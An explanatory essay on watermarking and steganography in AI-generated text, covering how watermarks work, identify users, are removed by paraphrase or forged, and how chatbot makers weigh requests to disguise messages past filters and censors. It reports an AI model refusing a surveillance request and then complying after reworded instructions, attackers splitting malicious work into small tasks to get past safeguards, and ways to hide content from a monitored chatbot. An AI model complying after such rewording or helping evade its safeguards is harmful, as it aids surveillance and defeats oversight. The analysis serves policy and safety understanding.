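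Suppose that after "The parcel arrived on" the key marks "Tuesday" and "time" as green, and the program doubles their weight. The program then rescales the probabilities of the four possible next words so that they add up to 1. "Tuesday" rises from 0.25 to 0.34 and "time" from 0.20 to 0.28, while "Monday" falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and "Friday" from 0.25 to 0.17. The chance of a green word rises from 45 to 62 per cent.

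The company can later test a text with the same key, which shows which words were green without the model or the original question. In unmarked text, about half would be green by chance. Fewer than one unmarked text in 2,000 would have at least 124 green tokens out of 200. For the same share of green tokens in a 400-token text, the chance is about one in a million.

The other kind of watermark uses the key to make the random draw, without changing the probabilities. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed a rule equivalent to the one in *STEALTH*, which gives each possible token a random number and tends to choose tokens with small ones. The numbers average 1 in unmarked text. When the choice is as open as the one in the parcel sentence, the chosen token's number averages about 0.26, so the company can recalculate the numbers and check whether they are unusually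 low. Where the next word is nearly certain, either kind of watermark leaves little trace, for the same reason that steganography can hide little there.

Google uses SynthID-Text, a more elaborate version of the same idea, in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text's developers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a trial on nearly 20 million answers.

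A watermark closely fits the definition of steganography. The model's answer is the cover text, the company holds the key, and the message is a single bit meaning "our model wrote this". The main difference from Alice's letter is that the person who posts the text didn't write the message and may not know it is there.

### Could the mark identify the user?

A watermark can carry more than one bit. A company would need 30 bits to give each of a billion users a number. Wenjie Qu and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (2024), hid 20 bits, enough to number about a million users, in texts of 200 tokens (about 150 words). They recovered all 20 bits 97.6 per cent of the time.

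A company could instead give each user a separate key and test a suspicious text against all of them. At an error rate of one in a million, testing a billion keys would produce about a thousand wrong matches, so this method needs longer texts than testing a single key would.

Neither China's rules nor Article 50 requires a mark that identifies the user. Article 50 requires only a sign that the text is artificial. It does not forbid including a user's number, but that number would be personal data, which EU companies need a legal reason to process. China's rules link text to users more closely. The reference number in the file lets a company find its record of the content, and services that publish users' material must check those users' real identities, usually through a phone number. A company may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for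 labelling it, but the company must then record who received the text and keep that log for at least six months.

For most chatbot users, the company's logs are a greater risk than the watermark. If a dissident pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a leaflet, the police can use the watermark to identify the company, then ask it to search its stored conversations for the same words. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no such logs and can usually switch off any watermark the software adds.

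### What editing removes

A visible label takes one keystroke to delete, and a label in the file disappears when somebody copies the text. A watermark in the choice of words lasts longer because it is spread over the whole text. In the green-and-red scheme, each test depends on a token and the one before it, so replacing one word spoils two tests. If an editor replaces 30 per cent of the words at random, about half the tests still work, and the company needs roughly four times as much text to detect the watermark with the same confidence.

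Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in a follow-up study that the test could still detect the watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, but it needed about 800 tokens on average at an error rate of one in 100,000. Few posts are that long. Translating the text into another language and back, or having an unmarked model rewrite it, removes more of the watermark. In the EU, the people the watermark is meant to expose, such as anyone running fake accounts in bulk, can therefore remove it easily. In China, removing it would also be illegal, but the police would have to learn that the text had been labeled before they could enforce the law.

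Watermarks can also be forged. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović and colleagues sent questions to a watermarked model until they had worked out which words the key favoured, at a cost of under 50 dollars. They could then write text that passed as the model's more than 80 per cent of the time. If watermarks identified users, a forger who had collected enough of one person's chatbot answers might be able to put that person's watermark on a text that person had never seen.

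## Should makers of text generators help people hide messages?

Companies hide watermarks in their chatbots' answers. Users also ask these chatbots to hide or disguise messages, and the companies have to decide which requests to meet.

### Four requests

Imagine four people who use the same chatbot:

- A journalist pastes in a report on a protest and asks for a version that will get past the state censor.
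- A recruiter for a neo-Nazi group pastes in an invitation and asks for a version that will pass a hate-speech filter.
- A teenager asks for words for suicidal feelings that moderators won't remove.
- A user pastes in an encrypted note and asks the chatbot to hide it in a recipe.

The first three could all type, "Reword this so that the filter lets it through but my readers still understand." The chatbot can learn more from the pasted text, but the recruiter can call his group a heritage hiking club or claim to be testing the filter. A censor can send the journalist's exact request to collect new wordings of a banned sentence for a blocklist. The encrypted note reveals almost nothing, because a source's message to a reporter looks just like a drug dealer's price list when both are encrypted with a good cipher.

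Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that works best overall. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a rewording, of whom 950 fear that a platform punishes words like "kill", 40 are trying to get past a state censor, and ten are recruiting extremists. Refusing everybody fails 99 people for each recruiter it hinders, so it is worthwhile only if helping a recruiter does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one of the others does good. That seems unlikely for a few synonyms but more plausible for instructions for an attack. These numbers are invented, and the companies that make text generators can only guess at the real ones.

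A chatbot asked to hide an encrypted note in a recipe can't do it well, because it doesn't control the random draw that picks its tokens. It could work a few agreed keywords into the recipe, or write software that hides the note properly using an open model on the user's own computer.

### The case for helping

Supporters of helping argue that people are entitled to evade unjust censorship. Few people would deny this to someone reporting a massacre that the government wants forgotten. But a recruiter whose messages are blocked also thinks the filter is unjust, and the censor thinks the deletion is right, so somebody has to decide between them. If the company decides, a few people in California set the limits of speech in other countries. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for not training its models to obey only instructions that seem good for society, which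 is that the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

A company could use human rights law to judge which censorship is unjust. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, urge Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to that law. Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, complains in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Claude's constitution is "about vibes, not rights". The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, lets a state restrict speech only by law, for a listed purpose such as public order, and only as far as necessary. It also obliges states to ban incitement to racial or religious hatred. By that test, it is unjust to delete every mention of the Tiananmen killings but not to filter out calls to attack a minority.

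China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so its government can say the standard doesn't bind it. A chatbot also lacks facts it would need to apply the test. A government that blocks rumours during an ethnic riot may be saving lives or hiding what its police did, and the chatbot can't tell which from the request alone. Still, the clearest cases are common, and refusing to help in them is not neutral, because a chatbot that turns the journalist away on the grounds that local law forbids the report has adopted the censor's judgement.

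Supporters of helping also argue that encryption draws attention to the people who use it. This is true in Xinjiang, but not in places where most people already use encrypted apps. In those places, a chatbot that suggests hiding notes in recipes gives bad advice, because an ordinary encrypted app is easier to use and less likely to fail. The argument also doesn't apply to the journalist, who wants strangers to read the report.

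Text generators make cover text easy to produce, so a person who can't write a convincing letter about tomatoes can now generate a hundred. But that text isn't necessarily safe to send, especially if it doesn't sound like the sender. A chatbot also lacks up-to-date information about what a platform's filter catches. Its confident rewording may persuade a frightened person to post, under a registered name, something that censors will understand by next month. A company that helps a journalist hide messages should at least have its chatbot warn of these risks.

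### The case for refusing

The simplest reason to refuse is that hidden messages help dangerous people. But organised groups gain little from a chatbot's help with codes, because neo-Nazis already have their own number and emoji codes and intelligence agencies write their own software. A chatbot helps recruiters more by producing many versions of a message. It can word the same invitation differently for each of 10,000 people, so software that looks for near-copies of banned posts has little to match. A company can limit this without refusing single rewordings, for example by looking for accounts that ask for hundreds of versions of one message.

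Filters also protect people, and a chatbot's substitutes for blocked words would get past both the platform's filters and the ones users set up for themselves. But filters wrongly silence many of the people they are meant to protect.

A known code for suicide may bring up a helpline number on TikTok, but a word that a chatbot has just made up won't, and the teenager's friends may not understand it either. If the chatbot simply refuses, though, the teenager may conclude that nobody wants to hear about their feelings. The best response is probably to help the teenager describe those feelings plainly, which the large platforms generally allow as long as people don't describe methods. The chatbot can also give a helpline number and encourage the teenager to tell someone they trust.

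A stronger reason for refusing is that the chatbot can't check who is asking. Makers of thesauruses can't either, but a thesaurus doesn't adapt a message to a particular filter. In the first three cases, the chatbot has the plain text, so a company could judge a request by what readers will understand after decoding the message. The chatbot should refuse to disguise anything it would refuse to write in plain words, such as the recruiter's invitation, but it can help disguise the journalist's report if it would help write it. The recruiter can't easily avoid this test, because a chatbot needs the invitation's meaning to disguise it well. The test fails if the recruiter splits the work into harmless pieces, and it doesn't apply to the encrypted note, whose meaning is hidden from the chatbot.

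Some companies would also refuse because they have to obey local law. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, reportedly after the authorities threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. Protecting employees is a serious reason to comply, but it applies only in countries where a company has employees.

### What the companies' rules allow

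The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and the 2025 terms of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

| Company | Censorship and surveillance | Getting round filters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans finding content for a government to censor, and tracking people without their consent | Bans circumventing the guardrails or terms of other platforms |
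| OpenAI | Bans interfering with human rights and profiling people; requires approval for police and intelligence uses | Bans circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards; has no clause on other platforms' filters |
| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Bans circumventing "abuse protections or safety filters"; allows exceptions where public benefit outweighs harm |
| DeepSeek | Places the service under the law of mainland China | Bans unlawful content, which Chinese law defines very broadly |

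Read literally, Anthropic's clause on other platforms covers the journalist, the recruiter and the teenager. It appears under the heading of fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, though, so the company may have spammers in mind. Another clause bans breaking any law in the user's jurisdiction, which could rule out helping the journalist in the countries with the harshest censorship. But Anthropic also forbids using its models to find content for a government to censor, so it evidently doesn't regard state censors as ordinary rule-makers. OpenAI's policy leaves more room for the journalist. Google's example of circumvention is about people manipulating its own models, so it is unclear whether its ban also covers evading a censor's filter.

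The recruiter breaks Anthropic's ban on promoting hateful behaviour, however the invitation is worded. OpenAI bans hate-based violence and harassment, which may not cover a carefully worded invitation. Both companies ban help with self-harm, and Anthropic also bans instructions for hiding it from others, but the teenager wants to tell people, which is close to the opposite. Neither company lists hidden messages as a banned use, so whether the recipe request is allowed depends on what the note is for, which the chatbot can't determine.

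OpenAI and Anthropic both make promises about surveillance. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI commits that nobody should ever use them for persecution or mass surveillance. Its principles for national security work also rule out support for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic may agree to different limits with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI approves some police and intelligence uses case by case.

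Licences for models that people can download matter less. Norelli and Bronstein used Meta's Llama 3 to hide a protest in a boar recipe. Meta's acceptable use policy for the model forbids unlawful uses and passing off its output as human writing. Alice would break the second rule by posting the recipe as her own. But Meta would have to find her to enforce the rule, and it has little reason to sue a dissident over a recipe. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, neither of which restricts what people use the model for.

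### Chatbots under China's censors

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in mainland China. A journalist there who uses one through a VPN breaks the company's rules and risks trouble with the police. The legal alternative is a Chinese chatbot. Under rules in force since August 2023, Chinese providers must "uphold the core socialist values". If they find a user doing something illegal with the service, they must keep the records and report it to the authorities.

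In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested how five Chinese LLM services block questions. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated every question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service, which showed text that the company sent but the screen did not display.

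Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The study counted only blocking by filters outside the model. Companies can also train the model itself to avoid a subject or repeat the official line, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that it answered freely.

Some filters blocked a question before it reached the model, some blocked it after a web search, and others checked the answer as the model wrote it. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the service sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping to their computer but displayed a content warning on the screen. DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly the whole answer before cutting it off. The filters blocked questions very consistently, but whether they blocked an answer depended on what the model happened to write. Only 29 of the 349 affected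 questions led to a blocked answer on all five attempts.

Four of the services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" every time in both forms of Chinese. A young person who comes across the phrase can't ask these chatbots to explain it, so chatbot censorship also weakens codes that depend on newcomers learning them. The companies have updated these services since March 2025, so the exact counts have probably changed. But the companies still have a duty to censor and report, so anyone who asks a Chinese chatbot to disguise a banned post is showing it to a company that must enforce the ban.

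### The watchers use the same tools

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among its users between January and July. The company linked one group of accounts to a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that monitored religious groups. The users had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file noted the person's links to China, any scandals, and their *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handle"), something that officials could use as leverage. According to Anthropic, a single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts.

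Another operation used Claude to read 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day, score them by political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. Anthropic judged, with medium confidence, that a contractor was doing this for government clients. In a third case, a user asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user tried again with different instructions, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for "control".

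The only evidence for these cases is Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. Anthropic gains by appearing vigilant, though it also published embarrassing failures, including one case in which Claude complied across many sessions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports a similar account from OpenAI, that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) adds that a person with such links had used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

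The observer's tasks in these cases were mostly ordinary office work, such as translating, summarising and filling in templates. Such requests are hard for filters to recognise, as a recruiter's are. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that more powerful models are making it easier to spy on dissidents and journalists. This strengthens the case for helping the journalist, because a company that refuses the journalist but fails to stop the police has in effect helped the police. But it doesn't mean the company should drop its rules on hiding messages, because enforcing its rules on surveillance better may be the easiest remedy.

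### How much does a refusal change?

A company's refusal can't stop a determined person with a computer. Calgacus needs only an 8-billion-parameter model and a laptop, and its demonstration runs from a smartphone. Norelli and Bronstein used an open model, Qwen3 8B, to hide the protest against Caesar in a recipe written in Chinese. When people run a model on their own computers, no company receives the request, so none can refuse it.

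The watchers can use open models too. A consultant who worked for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform flagged people who used encryption or a VPN, as the police did in Alice's town. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working. In another case, Iranian users built fake pages for censorship-circumvention tools, and the pages infected only visitors from inside Iran. Claude refused nine of their ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well once the users divided the job into small web development tasks.

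Refusals therefore affect casual users most. Installing a model and a hiding program takes more effort than typing a request, and journalists who rarely managed to use PGP are unlikely to try. Some of the people a refusal stops are beginners on the recruiter's side, who might have done harm. But organised extremists and security services have time to find another way, while a frightened person with one message to send usually does not.

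Even if the chatbot helps, asking it may leave the journalist worse off. The conversation contains the plain report, the disguised version and a statement that the writer wants to evade the censor, all attached to one account. It rules out any innocent explanation that the post alone might have allowed. Anthropic's case studies quote what users typed and mention the jobs and locations they disclosed, so company staff can evidently read conversations when they investigate. The same monitoring that exposed the police units would expose a dissident if a court ordered the company to hand over the records or a hacker stole them. Human Rights in China found no evidence that the operators had seen other users' conversations, but it still advises rights defenders to be careful about what they share with AI tools.

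For the encrypted note, a company can probably help most by explaining how hiding works and where to find software that runs offline. The user can learn this without revealing that they have a message to hide. The program will remain on the user's laptop, which is a risk, but no outside company will hold the message. Criminals can get the same information, but they gain little from it because researchers have already published the methods.

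### When any text may hide another

The spread of hidden messages also affects people who never send one. Kahn reports that during the Second World War, American censors stopped people from playing chess by international mail and removed crossword puzzles from letters because examiners had no time to check them for hidden messages. They delayed one letter containing knitting instructions until an examiner had knitted the sweater. Nearly all of these puzzles and patterns were presumably innocent.

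Norelli and Bronstein argue that language models can write coherent text in which an unrelated message has determined every word, so a reader can no longer take coherence as evidence that somebody meant the text. They imagine a company that wants to sell forbidden answers, such as how to tamper with a gas meter. Its public chatbot gives a harmless reply, and the customer runs a small open model at home to extract the forbidden answer from it. Anyone who inspected the chatbot would see only the harmless reply. Researchers also study whether language models could themselves hide information in their output.

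Whether this kind of doubt harms innocent people depends on how observers respond to it. The mere possibility that any recipe could contain a message is no reason to suspect a particular one, but the censors with the crossword puzzles treated it as one, and a modern observer who doesn't mind blocking harmless messages could do the same. People who write unusually would suffer most. If companies made hiding messages as easy as spellchecking, more texts would carry them, and observers would have more reason to search everyone. Wide innocent use might eventually make hidden messages as unremarkable as encrypted web traffic, but few businesses need to hide messages in ordinary text.

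A dishonest investigator could also use Calgacus to invent a hidden message. Its optional second prompt sets the subject of the hidden text, so the investigator could decode an innocent letter with a second prompt such as "Here is our plan to attack the barracks". If the letter's token ranks were low, the result would read like a plan, and the investigator could present it as the letter's real content. The defence could respond by producing an equally convincing plan from one of the investigator's own letters, if the court allowed and understood the demonstration.
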